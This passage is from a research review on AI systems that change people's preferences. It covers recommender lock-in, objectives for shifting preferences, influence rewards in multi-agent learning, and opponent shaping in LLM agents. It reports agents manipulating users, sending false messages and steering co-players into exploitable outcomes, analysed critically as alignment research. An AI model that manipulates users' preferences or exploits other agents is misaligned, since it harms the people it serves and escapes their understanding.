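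Ideally, the baseline also restarts from the actual state at each decision. If a user has taken up chess since last month, the recommender scores today's choices for a chess player. Carroll and colleagues' penalty instead always compares the user with who they were at the start, or with who they would otherwise have become since then.

### The person on the path

In a small example of how the objective works, an agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. If it takes the long way round, the ice cream melts and the agent gets a reward of 1. The short way gives a reward of 10, but a person is standing on it, next to a river. The person's position is the delicate state.

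| Action | If the person is on the path | If the person is in the river |
|---|---|---|
| Take the long way | Reward 1; the episode ends | Reward 1; the episode ends |
| Take the short way | Nothing happens | Reward 10; the episode ends |
| Push the person | Reward 0; the person falls in | Nothing happens |

An agent that maximizes ordinary reward pushes the person into the river, takes the short way and earns 10. The path-specific agent scores its options as if the person will stay on the path whatever it does. On that assumption, pushing would not clear the short way, so the agent takes the long way and earns 1.

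The path-specific agent's lower reward is intentional. If the designers believe that pushing someone into a river deserves a penalty of 11, the ordinary agent's result is worth −1 and the path-specific agent's is worth 1. Designers who knew the penalty could add it to the reward, but the method is meant for states where nobody knows what the penalty should be.

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt then gave the agent a one-in-ten chance of acting at random at each step, so it sometimes pushed the person into the river by accident. When this happened, the agent took the short way, since the person was already in the river. Its average reward was 1.43, or 0.9 after subtracting 11 for each push, which implies an accident in about one run in twenty. An agent that took the long way even after an accident would have scored only about 0.5.

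Adapting like this is sensible if the damage cannot be undone. But the agent has no incentive to help the person out of the water. Similarly, if a path-specific recommender accidentally gives someone a taste for conspiracy theories, it has no incentive to reverse the change and will go on to recommend content that suits the new taste.

### Less drift in the news simulation

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt also tried the method on Krueger and colleagues' simulated news service, where population-based training had sped up the drift in users' tastes. They treated tastes as delicate, but not loyalty, which determines how often users visit, because they thought it fair for a service to earn loyalty by being good.

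They changed only the score used to choose which learners to copy during training. Each learner's score now reflected how well it would have done if users' tastes had followed a baseline. The fixed state kept users' tastes as they were at the start. The policy baseline used a simulation of the tastes users would have developed with random recommendations. The state baseline assumed that each user's favourite topic became slightly more appealing at every step.

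Across 100 runs with different random seeds, all three versions reduced the drift in tastes by similar amounts, with the policy baseline reducing it slightly more than the others. Accuracy was about the same as under ordinary training. Loyalty changed as quickly as before, as intended, and the extra calculation added less than 15% to the training time.

Tastes still drifted because users came to like whatever they saw, which made the environment unstable. An accurate recommender kept showing them the topics they already liked, so it would have strengthened those tastes even with no incentive to do so.

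The test shows that removing the incentive can slow drift with little loss of accuracy. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt don't measure whether users ended up better off, because they don't know which tastes would be desirable. The decision not to treat loyalty as delicate is also a moral choice. A designer worried about compulsive use might treat the habit of visiting as delicate too, and the recommender would then have no incentive to encourage frequent visits.

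### Why experiments cannot measure the effect

To calculate the path-specific score exactly, a platform would have to know what happens when it shows a user one post while the user's opinions develop as if it had shown another. It can randomly assign people to the two posts, but each person's opinions will respond to the post they saw.

The difficulty becomes serious when an action has an intermediate effect that matters in two ways. Suppose half of a platform's users read on after a political post, and half read on after a cookery post. Reading on makes people more interested in news and gives them the chance to click on a later news article, which they do only if their interest has grown.

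To score the political post with the cookery post as the default, the platform needs the share of people who would read on after the political post *and* whose interest would have grown after the cookery post. That share is 50% if the same people read on after either post, and zero if the posts appeal to opposite halves of the audience. In either case, a randomized experiment would show half of each group reading on. Because nobody can be in both groups, the experiment can only narrow the share to between 0 and 50%.

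Farquhar, Carey and Everitt rely on a 2005 theorem by Avin, Shpitser and Pearl. An experiment cannot identify a path-specific effect if the action affects a variable that affects the outcome both through a path the objective keeps and through a path it removes. In the example, whether the user reads on is such a variable. A recommender that acts over many steps has many of these variables, because what a user does today affects both later clicks and later tastes. Generally, only effects within a single step avoid this problem.

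Designers can still calculate the score in a simulation, where they can run the same user through both histories with the same random numbers. With real users they must make assumptions, some of which may at least narrow the range of possible scores. A bad estimate of the natural course will lead to worse recommendations, but it will not restore the incentive as long as the estimate does not depend on the agent's action. Designers must also decide which variables belong in the causal diagram and find a way to observe users' beliefs or tastes, at least partly.

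### Frozen models and lock-in

The frozen preference model, proposed by Everitt and colleagues, is a simpler practical form of the fixed-state method. Engineers train a model of the original user, stop updating it, and reward the recommender for the clicks that model predicts. The recommender still has an incentive to show people what they originally liked, because that raises predicted clicks.

Everitt and colleagues suggest keeping the effects of earlier posts out of these predictions by training the model to predict the clicks each post would receive if the platform offered it alone. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* suggests collecting data by showing each user only one post. Such data would reveal little about any particular person, which is a serious drawback for a system meant to personalize.

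A frozen model of someone's preferences also goes out of date. According to *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), many applications of AI alignment rely on static snapshots of people's preferences and overlook how these might shift. When people outgrow the snapshot, a system that still acts on it will make poor recommendations and may also hold them back.

Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, model this effect for personal AI assistants. A user's values *V* move towards those that suit current social conditions, *E*, but also towards the assistant's model of the user, *M*. The model in turn follows the user:

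dV/dt = α(M − V) + w(E − V),  dM/dt = λ(V − M).

Here α is the strength of the assistant's influence, *w* is how quickly the user adapts to conditions, and λ is how quickly the assistant updates its model. If conditions change at a steady speed *v*, the user ends up behind them by a distance of

v(α + λ) / (λw).

With the paper's default values (α = λ = 0.1, *w* = 0.05), the user lags twice as far behind as someone with no assistant. That factor rises to eleven if the assistant updates its model ten times more slowly. If the model is frozen, a user who needs to adapt to a single lasting change gets only a third of the way.

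In this model, people use an assistant less only when its picture of them no longer matches their values, and the assistant's influence keeps the two close together. People can therefore keep using an assistant that holds them back. Tomašev and colleagues simulated an extreme change in conditions and found that users under strong influence remained badly adapted while still using the assistant heavily. Users under weak influence recovered quickly.

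The model assumes that assistants pull people towards their past values, so it provides no evidence that real ones do. It also assumes that one set of values suits each environment best, which many people would dispute. Its contribution is to show that the damage depends on how quickly the assistant updates as well as on how much influence it has.

In their 2024 paper on changing reward functions, Carroll and colleagues use "reward lock-in" to describe an AI system keeping someone in a particular state of mind by continuing to serve the preferences they had there. Suppose Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when he starts using the system. If his initial preferences are used to judge the system, it should expose him to conspiracy theories at every step. If he somehow recovered, the best policy would be to convert him again, whatever he now wanted. Retraining the system on Bob's latest preferences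 might not help, because if he is locked in, he will ask for more conspiracy theories.

Even a therapy chatbot built with good intentions can have this problem. If it learns what a client wants while the client still endorses unhealthy patterns of thought, it may keep encouraging those patterns after the client would otherwise have begun to question them. Tomašev and colleagues cite the philosopher L. A. Paul, who argues that some experiences transform people in ways they could not have evaluated beforehand. Holding people to their present values could prevent such experiences.

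### The reluctant poet

Judging by initial preferences can cause lock-in, but it can also lead an assistant to change someone, as it does with Derek, the would-be poet from the earlier example. Once the assistant has made him a poet, he hates the life and gives each further step a score of −10. The assistant ignores those scores because only the original Derek's scores count.

The assistant never tries to change what Derek wants, but his preferences change as it pursues the life he asked for. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt would call this an unstable delicate state, because the incentive to control his preferences is gone but the side effect is harmful. Judging by the preferences he would have had without the assistant gives the same result, because he would have kept dreaming of poetry without writing any.

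Carroll and colleagues point out that in examples like this, there is no limit to how unhappy the best policy can make the changed person, because that person's misery has no effect on the initial person's score.

### Eight ways to choose the judge

Every remedy so far depends on a decision about whose preferences count. Carroll and colleagues introduce the problem with the example of Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that and order her a burger. The assistant can't do this without overriding her earlier request.

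They compare eight objectives, each of which answers the question differently:

- *Real-time*: the person scores each step as they are at that step.
- *Final*: the person as they are at the end scores everything.
- *Initial*: the person as they were at the start scores everything.
- *Natural*: each step gets the score it would have had from the person they would have become without the system.
- *Constrained*: the system maximizes real-time scores, but may not alter the natural course of the person's preferences.
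- *Myopic*: the system counts only the person's score for the present step.
- *Privileged*: the designer picks one version of the person to score everything.
- *Unanimous*: every version of the person must find the policy at least as good as doing nothing.

The next table shows the best policy under each objective in four of their examples. Bob starts out disliking conspiracy theories, Diana starts out tired on the couch, and the planning horizon for both is at least three steps. For the news reader, doing nothing means showing ordinary news.

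| Objective | Bob and conspiracy theories | Derek and poetry | News reader and clickbait | Diana and exercise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Expose him | Leave him alone | News, then clickbait at the last step | Nudge her |
| Final | Expose him | Make him a poet until the last step | News | Nudge her |
| Initial | Leave him alone | Make him a poet | Clickbait | Leave her alone |
| Natural | Leave him alone | Make him a poet | Clickbait | Leave her alone |
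| Constrained | Leave him alone | Leave him alone | News | Leave her alone |
| Myopic | Leave him alone | Make him a poet | Clickbait | Leave her alone |
| Privileged | Depends on the version | Depends on the version | Depends on the version | Depends on the version |
| Unanimous | Leave him alone | Leave him alone | News | Leave her alone |

The real-time objective converts Bob, but it is also one of the few that spare Derek, because it would count his scores as an unhappy poet while he was unhappy. Every objective that takes any risk allows at least one bad outcome.

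Judging by final preferences gives a system the most freedom to manipulate. The objective is still appealing because people often understand an experience better afterwards. Under the real-time objective, it took three steps for converting Bob to earn more reward than leaving him alone. Under the final-preference objective it takes one, because a single exposure produces a conspiracy theorist who gives that step +100, whereas leaving Bob alone earns +10. Carroll and colleagues see a resemblance to standard training from human feedback, in which people rate a chatbot's answer after reading it, when the answer may already have persuaded them.

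In Derek's case, the final objective leads to a strange policy in which the system makes him a poet, then stops encouraging him at the last step. He presumably returns to dreaming of poetry, and with these final preferences he approves of all the writing that made him miserable.

A designer who picks a privileged version of the person could try to choose the wisest one. Some philosophers have proposed judging by an ideal observer who is fully informed, impartial and calm. In 2004 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed using what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. Nobody can put a real person into such a state and ask them, so a designer would have to guess. Even the right choice would not guarantee that the person kept the privileged preferences. For example, if a designer privileges ambitious Derek's preferences, the best policy still changes them.

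Bob's and Diana's numbers are identical, so any objective based only on those numbers must treat them alike. If the system should nudge Diana and leave Bob alone, then no ninth objective of this kind can handle all the cases, because it will get at least one of these two wrong.

Carroll and colleagues accept that the scores leave out things that matter, such as whether the person was misled. But they doubt that a better model could include everything relevant to whether a change is legitimate, because designers learn the scores by asking people or observing them, which is unlikely to capture it all. A social media company would have to get this right for every hobby, holiday destination and political party that its recommendations might promote.

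Their analysis also assumes that the designer already knows every version of the person and how each action would change them, so better measurement of preferences would not settle the question.

### When every version of the person must agree

The unanimous objective avoids choosing a judge by giving every version of the person a veto. Carroll and colleagues call a policy π unambiguously desirable if

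EU(π; θ) ≥ EU(doing nothing; θ)

for every cognitive state θ that some policy could bring about. EU(π; θ) is the total score that a person in state θ would expect to give the policy, and it covers every step, including those when they would be in some other state. Among the policies that pass, the objective selects one that no other passing policy beats for some version of the person without being worse for another.

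Under this rule, each version of the person compares the policy only with inaction, so no one has to compare one version's scores with another's. The rule also excludes the case described earlier, in which the real-time objective influenced a user even though every version of that user preferred to be left alone. The other seven objectives can all produce a policy that some version of the person considers worse than having no system.

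The rule can permit action. In one example, Taylor cannot decide whether to become a cook or a teacher, and an AI system could talk Taylor into either. Each future Taylor would prefer the career they ended up in, but both agree with the present Taylor that staying undecided is the worst outcome. The rule therefore permits the system to encourage either career, but it provides no basis for choosing between them, so the system has to choose between two very different lives by an arbitrary tie-break.

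More often the versions disagree about whether to act. The natural Bob scores inaction at +30 over three steps. A single exposure to conspiracy theories would lower that total to −80, so he vetoes any policy that includes one, and the system can only do nothing. Diana's tired self likewise vetoes every nudge.

The veto extends to versions of a person that will never exist. Suppose a system could warn Bob about financial scams. Bob would welcome the warnings, but the conspiracy theorist he might have become would regard them as propaganda. The system won't turn Bob into that person, but because it could, that person's objection blocks the warnings. A system that can change people in more ways has to satisfy more possible versions of them, so it tends to be allowed fewer actions.

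Carroll and colleagues suggest that if no action passes, developers should ask whether to build the system at all. Asking this doesn't fully resolve the problem for a recommender, because the designer chooses what counts as "doing nothing", and every other policy has to meet that standard.

### Accepting imperfect trade-offs

Carroll and colleagues conclude that there may be no correct objective for people whose preferences change, and that developers will have to choose between two risks. A cautious system may withhold help that people would be glad of. A less cautious one relies on someone's judgement about which influence is acceptable, and that judgement may be wrong.

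They remain cautiously optimistic because people face the same problem with one another. Teachers, friends and doctors change what others want, often acceptably, without a theory of whose preferences should count. Similarly, theorists have proved that no method of combining people's preferences satisfies every reasonable requirement, yet societies still hold elections and argue about which flaws to tolerate.

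Some institutions exist partly to change preferences. Kanwal and Tran cite moral education, which tries to develop fairness and self-control, and public health campaigns against smoking. They also argue that a person has several layers of preference at once, from passing urges to long-term commitments and values. On this view, when Diana is tired, she may want to stay on the couch and also want to be someone who exercises. A nudge could then serve a preference she already has, whereas nothing in Bob's story suggests that he ever wanted to believe in conspiracies.

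This gives designers a reason to treat the two cases differently, but doing so requires information that neither clicks nor a single set of scores contains. The model used by Carroll and colleagues also lacks this information, because its users can score what a system does but cannot directly state their preferences about being changed. The paper suggests adding such preferences, so that a person could welcome help with exercise and refuse political persuasion.

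Another possibility is to give some weight to every version of the person's preferences. Tomašev and colleagues cite the philosopher Richard Pettigrew, who argues that a person whose values change should be guided by a weighted combination of their past, present and expected future values. This is a plausible way for a person to respect all of those values when making their own decisions. But an AI system that can influence the person's future values could still gain by making their future self easy to please, unless the weights prevent it.

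The comparison with teachers and doctors has limits too. A teacher usually answers to parents and colleagues, and a pupil can often tell what the teacher is trying to do. A recommender makes small choices for millions of people, few of whom could notice a shift in their own tastes. Its owner also has a financial interest in how those tastes change. Carroll and colleagues show that the problem would be hard even for a developer who cared only about users' welfare, and they expect commercial pressure to make it worse.

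## Rewards for influencing other agents, compared with the recommender

A platform can only guess what its users value. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, designers write each agent's task reward, so they know what counts as a gain for every agent. But the influence reward proposed by Jaques and colleagues does not use this information. An agent earns the reward by changing what another agent does, so agents can learn without seeing one another's rewards. Jaques and colleagues do not discuss recommenders, so the comparison is an inference from how each reward works.

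### Calculating the influence reward

At each step, the influencer *k* receives

r = αe + βc,

where *e* is its task reward, *c* is its influence reward, and α and β are their weights. Calculating *c* takes four steps:

1. The influencer acts, and the training software records how likely the influenced agent *j* is to take each of its possible next actions.
2. The software replaces the influencer's action with others it might have taken, keeps everything else the same, and records *j*'s probabilities in each case.
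3. It averages these probabilities, giving more weight to actions that the influencer was more likely to take.
4. It measures how far *j*'s actual probabilities are from this average.

In symbols,

c = Σ D[p(aⱼ | aₖ, sⱼ) ‖ p(aⱼ | sⱼ)],

where the sum runs over the other agents, sⱼ is what agent *j* observes, and p(aⱼ | sⱼ) is the average. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which for two sets of probabilities *p* and *q* is Σ p ln(p/q). It is zero when they are identical and grows as they move apart.

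Suppose that one of the two cooks from the earlier example shouts "Stove!" half the time and says nothing otherwise. The other cook goes to the stove with probability 0.9 after a shout and 0.1 after silence, so on average the probabilities of going and staying are both 0.5. A shout therefore earns

0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.37 nats,

a nat being the unit of information that goes with natural logarithms. If the sauce was burning, the cook who ran to the stove gains. If the shout was a trick to clear the way to the fridge, that cook loses. The influence reward is 0.37 nats in both cases.

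Jaques and colleagues prove that the reward, averaged over the influencer's actions, equals the mutual information between the two agents' actions, which measures how much one reveals about the other. By a standard identity,

I(Aⱼ; Aₖ) = H(Aⱼ) − H(Aⱼ | Aₖ),

where H(Aⱼ) is how unpredictable the influenced agent's action is to someone who doesn't know what the influencer did, and H(Aⱼ | Aₖ) is how unpredictable it is to someone who does. In the kitchen these are 0.693 and 0.325 nats, and the difference is again about 0.37.

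### Results in Cleanup and Harvest

Jaques and colleagues tested the reward in two games, each with five agents that earn one point per apple. In Cleanup, apples grow only if an agent cleans a river, and agents cannot pick apples while cleaning. In Harvest, apples grow back faster when more of them are left nearby, so picking too many ruins the orchard. Each agent can gain in the short term by acting selfishly, but all of them would earn more if they cooperated.

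They tried three versions of the reward. In the basic version, the influencers act first and the software reads the other agents' policies directly. In the communication version, agents also send each other symbols, and the influence reward trains their choice of symbol. In the third version, each agent learns to predict what the others will do and uses those predictions to calculate its influence. The next table gives the group's total reward at the end of training. "Inequity aversion" is an earlier method that penalizes agents whose rewards differ too much from the group's, which requires them to see one another's rewards.

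| Training method | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| Standard algorithm | 89 | 485 |
| Inequity aversion | 275 | 750 |
| Influence, basic | 190 | 1,073 |
| Influence, communication | 166 | 951 |
| Influence, predicting others | 392 | 588 |

Every version beat the standard algorithm in both games, but none beat inequity aversion in both. These results are for the best settings Jaques and colleagues found, but the advantage over the standard algorithm also held across the five best settings.

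A group can score a high total even when one agent does badly. When Jaques and colleagues rewarded agents directly for the group's total in Cleanup, at least one agent got nothing in every solution that scored more than 20. In Harvest, the total rises if one agent never learns to pick apples, because the others have less competition, so the researchers excluded such runs. They also multiplied the totals by a measure of equality, and agents with the influence reward still did best.

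One Cleanup game suggests how the reward can lead to cooperation. The influencer learned to signal through its movements, although it had no separate way to send messages. It moved only when it was going after an apple, while agents without the reward wandered about. When it moved, another agent could infer that there was an apple outside its own field of view.

In the communication version, the more messages influenced an agent, the more task reward it tended to earn. Across 100 combinations of settings and random seeds, the correlation was 0.67 in Cleanup and 0.34 in Harvest. Jaques and colleagues take this as evidence that the messages were useful to the agents that received them. The correlations are consistent with that but do not establish it, since settings that help agents learn in general might improve both their use of messages and their apple collection. The Harvest correlation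 also leaves almost nine tenths of the variation in reward unexplained.

Jaques and colleagues caution that whether influence leads to cooperation may depend on the task and on how much weight the influence reward has relative to the task reward.

### Matching the parts of the two systems

The recommender and the influencer both act on another party whose response affects their reward, and the remaining parts line up as follows.

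| Part | Recommender | Agent with an influence reward |
|---|---|---|
| The party it affects | The user | The influenced agent |
| How it acts | A recommendation | An action or a message |
| Main reward | Engagement | Task reward |
| Extra reward for influence | None | The change in the other agent's next action |
| Recipient's welfare in the reward | Absent | Absent |
| Recipient's aims | Can change | Fixed by the designers |

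Neither the engagement reward nor the influence reward measures whether the recipient is better off. Shah, Polani and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, describe the influence reward as applying whether or not the influence benefits either agent. Engagement at least depends on something the user chose to do, while the influence reward depends only on how much the other agent's choice changed.

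A recommender influences users only as a means to engagement, which is why Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulated recommender did not target centrists. Rewarding it for influence itself would create an incentive to target any user whose response depended on what it showed them, including centrists.

An engagement reward favours changes in the user that produce more clicks, whereas the influence reward does not depend on which way the other agent changes. If a warning and a trick would each earn an agent 0.37 nats, the rest of its reward determines which it uses. The task reward may favour the warning in a game where agents gain by cooperating, and the trick in a competitive one. Jaques and colleagues mention an earlier design for a video-game opponent that sought influence over the player's next state while also trying to reduce the player's own control. In simple tests the opponent mostly just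 stayed near the player, so the design is evidence of a hostile use for such a reward, but not of a successful one.

### Predictable users and responsive agents

Russell worried that a recommender would make its users more predictable. A person who clicks on nine out of ten videos, whatever they are, is an ideal user for a platform that counts clicks. But a cook who goes to the stove nine times out of ten, whether or not anyone shouts, yields no influence reward, because shouting doesn't change the probability. By the identity for mutual information, the reward is high only when the influenced agent is hard to predict without seeing the influencer's action and easy to predict after seeing it.

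The influencer also has to vary its behaviour to keep earning the influence reward. If the cook in the example shouts 99% of the time, the average probability of going to the stove rises to 0.892, and each shout earns about 0.0003 nats. The average reward over shouts and silences falls from 0.37 to 0.017 nats. An influencer that always pushes in the same direction therefore earns almost nothing, whereas a recommender can benefit for years from pushing a user in one direction.

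With two possible actions, the average reward is highest, at about 0.69 nats, when the influenced agent does exactly what the influencer signals. The danger is that the influenced agent becomes obedient or dependent and stops using its own observations. This risk follows from the formula, but Jaques and colleagues did not observe it. In their communication experiment, influence rose above its average on fewer than 10% of steps, and they conclude that agents paid attention to messages selectively.

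Rewarding influence can also help the influenced agent. In a small test, one agent was trapped in a box, and another could either let it out or go on collecting unlimited apples. The standard algorithm never learned to open the box, but an agent with the influence reward opened it in 88% of runs, usually within the first few steps. Opening the box gave the agent more influence because a free agent can respond in more ways than a trapped one. However, the most influential action in this environment was also helpful, and the paper describes no matching test in which the most influential action would do harm.

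In the Cleanup game, the influencer's movements carried information because the other agent could not see the apple. An influencer might therefore gain by keeping another agent where it sees little and has to rely on signals. No agent in these experiments was found to do this, but the reward would not discourage it.

### Lasting changes in the influenced agent

An induced preference shift lasts beyond the recommendation that caused it, whereas the influence reward compares probabilities at a single step. Jaques and colleagues' more exact version of the formula holds fixed both what the influenced agent observes and its internal state, the memory its network carries from earlier steps:

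c = Σ D[p(aⱼ | aₖ, sⱼ, uⱼ) ‖ p(aⱼ | sⱼ, uⱼ)],

where uⱼ is that internal state. If a week of shouting has made the second cook jumpy, the jumpiness is part of uⱼ. It enters both sets of probabilities, so the influencer earns nothing for having caused it.

The influencer can still gain later from making the second cook more responsive. Suppose the cook initially goes to the stove with probability 0.7 after a shout and 0.3 after silence, which gives the influencer a reward of 0.08 nats per step. If the influencer could train the cook to respond with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the reward would rise to 0.37 nats per step. Over ten steps the gain is about 2.9 nats before discounting, enough to outweigh a considerable loss at the start. Jaques and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.99, so their agents counted such later rewards.

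The influencer's action therefore affects the other agent's internal state, which in turn affects later influence rewards. By Everitt and colleagues' criterion, this causal path is enough for a control incentive on the internal state to be possible. Kasirzadeh and Evans drew the same indirect path for recommenders, with the user's taste in place of the other agent's responsiveness. Conditioning on the internal state avoids directly rewarding lasting change, but a far-sighted influencer may still have an incentive to cause it. Nobody has measured whether agents with this reward act on that incentive.

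### Whether the influenced agent can protect itself

Jaques and colleagues argue that influence through messages avoids the problem of non-cooperative influence. An agent can ignore messages, and only the task reward trains its actions, so it should learn to act on a message only if doing so helps it earn that reward. They add that this may depend on repeated interaction, because an agent that sends false messages will lose its influence over time.

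Even with repeated interaction, this protection is limited. Suppose an agent gains 1 point for acting on a true message, loses 1 for acting on a false one, and gets 0 for ignoring a message. If it cannot tell true messages from false ones, it does best to act on all of them as long as more than half are true. A sender that is truthful 60% of the time therefore keeps its full influence, even when its messages are false. The agent gains an average of 0.2 points per message, which is more than the 0 it would get by ignoring them but less than the 1 it would get if all were true.

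The influence reward alone gives the sender no reason to lie, since true and false messages earn the same reward if the other agent believes them equally. A task reward can give it a reason, for example if a lie sends a rival away from the apples. In the settings that worked best, agents learned which messages to send from both rewards in Harvest and from the influence reward alone in Cleanup.

The argument also assumes that what counts as useful stays fixed. In these games it does, because an apple is always worth 1 point. A recommender's user is equally free to ignore a video, and may click only when they expect to enjoy it. But if earlier videos have changed their taste, they will judge new ones by a different standard. Once converted, Bob finds conspiracy theories useful and willingly listens to them. Selective listening protects the preferences a person has at the time, which earlier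 influence may already have changed.

Another assumption is that an agent is free to ignore messages, which can fail even if its reward never changes. In *Adversarial Cheap Talk*, Lu, Willi and colleagues (2022) trained an adversary that could only add messages to what another learner observed. It could not hide true information, alter the environment or the rewards, or see the learner's actions. It still harmed the learner's performance by interfering with how its network learned, while an adversary trained differently improved performance by sending useful features. By choosing messages during the learner's training, an adversary could also control the learner's behaviour afterwards. A neural network has to learn to ignore a message, and an adversary can exploit that learning process. Lu and colleagues trained their adversaries for these purposes, so the result does not show that rewarding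 influence would lead to the same behaviour.

Some designs also reward an agent for being influenced. In the basic version's best setting for Cleanup, the influenced agent received the influence reward too. In *Situation-Dependent Causal Influence-Based Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, Du, Ye and colleagues (2023) give each agent an extra reward equal to the average influence that the others have on it. They measure influence on the agent's next state and describe it as the others' ability to "take control" of the agent. One of their examples of strong influence is a robot standing close by in another robot's path. Their agents all share the same task reward, so none can gain at another's expense. In a game with conflicting interests, the same design would give an agent less reason to resist influence.

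### Agents that shape how others learn

Some multi-agent methods come closer to the recommender, because they use influence over another agent's learning as a means to a task reward. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, introduced one called LOLA. An ordinary learner adjusts its policy to do well against the other agent's present policy. A LOLA agent adjusts its policy to do well after the other agent has taken its next learning step. If θ₁ and θ₂ are the two agents' policy settings and V₁ is the first agent's expected total reward, it tries to increase

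V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂) ≈ V₁(θ₁, θ₂) + Δθ₂ · ∇V₁,

where Δθ₂ is the change that the second agent's learning will make and ∇V₁ measures how changes in θ₂ affect the first agent's reward. The first agent's behaviour affects Δθ₂, so it can choose behaviour that teaches the other agent something profitable.

Suppose that returning favours would make the other agent 5 percentage points more likely to cooperate after its next update, and betraying it would make it 5 points less likely. If each point is worth 0.03 to the first agent, the 10-point difference is worth 0.30, so the first agent should give up as much as 0.30 now to teach cooperation.

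In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, two ordinary learners usually learned to defect. Two LOLA agents learned tit-for-tat, in which each copies the other's last move, and cooperated. A LOLA agent playing against an ordinary learner received more reward than its opponent, and in a tournament against several other learning methods, LOLA had the highest average reward.

A recommender that plans over changes in its users' tastes has the same kind of objective as LOLA, which accounts for another agent's learning. But a recommender may change its users' goals, whereas LOLA changes how the other agent pursues its goals. Because the other agent's reward function stays the same in LOLA's games, researchers can compare the rewards it earns to check whether the influence left it worse off.

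Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, tested the idea with a small language model. One copy, the naive learner, updated its policy after each 20-round episode of a game. Another, the shaper, updated only after five episodes, using its total reward over all 100 rounds. The shaper could therefore learn how its behaviour in one episode affected what the other agent did in the next, which a learner that counted only one episode's reward would have had no reason to do.

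In the prisoner's dilemma, two naive learners settled into mutual defection. The shaper instead steered its co-player into outcomes that the shaper could exploit. It did the same in Chicken, where each player gains by going straight if the other swerves, and in matching pennies, where one player's gain is always the other's loss. In games that reward coordination, the same method led to better results for both players. As with the influence reward, whether influence did harm depended on the game. But the shaper had no influence reward, so these results are more direct evidence for the general worry about learners that profit from changing others than for a worry about the influence reward.

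LOLA's main weakness is that its agents assume they can shape a naive opponent without having to adapt to being shaped themselves. *COLA* (2022) calls them "arrogant" for this. *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* (2018) attributes some of LOLA's failures to agents that try to force compliance by pressing ahead, expecting their opponents to respond. A recommender that treats its users as part of the environment makes a similar assumption.

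### Rewarding a partner's stability

Wang, Shih and colleagues (2021), in *Influencing Towards Stable Multi-Agent Interactions*, rewarded an agent for keeping its partner's strategy stable, because it is hard to learn alongside a partner whose strategy keeps changing. Their example is beach volleyball, where two players may both go for a ball that lands between them. If one player clearly steps back every time, the other can settle into going for it.

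Their agent cannot see its partner's strategy, so a neural network estimates it from how the previous interaction went. If zⱼ is the estimate for interaction *j*, the agent's reward is

(1 − β) R_task − β d(zⱼ, zⱼ₋₁),

where *d* is the distance between two successive strategies and β is the weight on stability. The agent loses reward whenever its partner's strategy changes.

Wang and colleagues tested this in seven simulated tasks. In a driving task, a fast car has to pass a slow one. If the fast car moves into the left lane early, the slow car learns to keep right, but if it passes any other way, the slow car tries to cut it off next time. Only the agent with the stability reward learned to avoid every collision. In another task, a partner that named landmarks in code would keep the same code only if the agent came near the partner. The agent learned to take a detour to do this, and did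 better than an agent that could observe the partner's code from the start.

This scheme directly rewards making a partner easier to predict, which Russell feared a recommender would do to its users as a by-product. Neither part of the reward measures whether the strategy the partner settles into is good for the partner. In the driving task, a stable convention clearly helps both drivers, but in another version of the task, a partner might settle into always giving way.

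The influence reward requires the other agent's actions to vary. This is compatible with the stability reward, because a strategy can stay the same while the actions it produces change. An agent that always does what the influencer signals has a perfectly stable strategy and highly responsive actions, so it would give the influencer the highest reward under both. Wang and colleagues did not combine the two rewards. They used partners that followed fixed rules for when to change strategy, and they say that how to stabilize a person's behaviour needs further study.

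### Users who act strategically

Some users anticipate how a recommender will react, which makes them more like agents in a multi-agent game than parts of an environment. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, models a user whose deliberate side decides whether to engage with an item and whose impulsive side determines for how long. The recommender learns how the user tends to behave and chooses items to maximize engagement.

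One of Shirali's examples is a person who wants calm music while working but also likes a distracting singer. Suppose they listen to the singer for 30 minutes at a time and to calm music for 10. If they accept everything, the algorithm will play the singer. To make calm music the better choice for the algorithm, they have to accept the singer less than a third of the time, because 30 × ⅓ = 10. Each time they refuse, they give up some enjoyment now and get better recommendations only later.

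Shirali proves that each type of user has a critical planning horizon. Users who plan further ahead than this can steer the algorithm, while those who do not end up serving its objective, so the outcome depends on the user's planning as well as the recommender. The critical horizon can be long, but it can be shortened considerably by giving users a way to signal disapproval that takes a little effort, such as an extra click on a button that does nothing else. Shirali holds the user's interests fixed throughout a session, so the model shows how users can correct the algorithm's mistaken estimate of their preferences, but not that they can protect those preferences from change.

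*Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* does let opinions change. Its reactive user divides their chance of clicking by a fixed factor each time their opinion drifts further from its starting point than they tolerate. If the chance starts at 0.8 and the user halves it each time, it falls to 0.025 after five such occasions. The paper proves that if the recommendations would push a constantly clicking user beyond their tolerance, a reactive user's chance of clicking eventually falls to zero. The platform then gets nothing from this user, and an influence reward would also be zero, since the user's behaviour no longer depends on what the platform shows.

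This gives a recommender or an influencer a reason for restraint, but only if the other party notices the influence and objects to it. A restrained recommender could keep the drift just below the level at which the user would object. A system that can tell which users would object could also hold back only with them, much as the chatbots trained by Williams and colleagues behaved differently with different users.

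### Recent evidence on harmful influence

Shah and colleagues studied agents that seek "empowerment", which measures how much an agent's actions can affect its own future. Empowerment is closely related to the influence reward, which Jaques and colleagues describe as rewarding empowerment over another agent's actions. In one of Shah and colleagues' simulations, an elastic tendon joined the tips of two pendulums, and each agent controlled the force on one of them. When one agent was much stronger, it often held its own pendulum upright and used the tendon to restrict the other. When the agents were about equally strong, both pendulums could stand upright.

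Shah and colleagues then changed the stronger or weaker partner's objective to maximizing the *other* agent's empowerment. The agent receiving help could now get upright in many cases where it had been too weak to do so alone. Control over one's own future is a different objective from influence over others, so these experiments are only indirect evidence about the influence reward. They suggest that rewards for control can produce domination without any hostile goal. They also suggest that the balance of power between agents matters, which is relevant to recommenders because a platform has far more data and computing power than any of its users.

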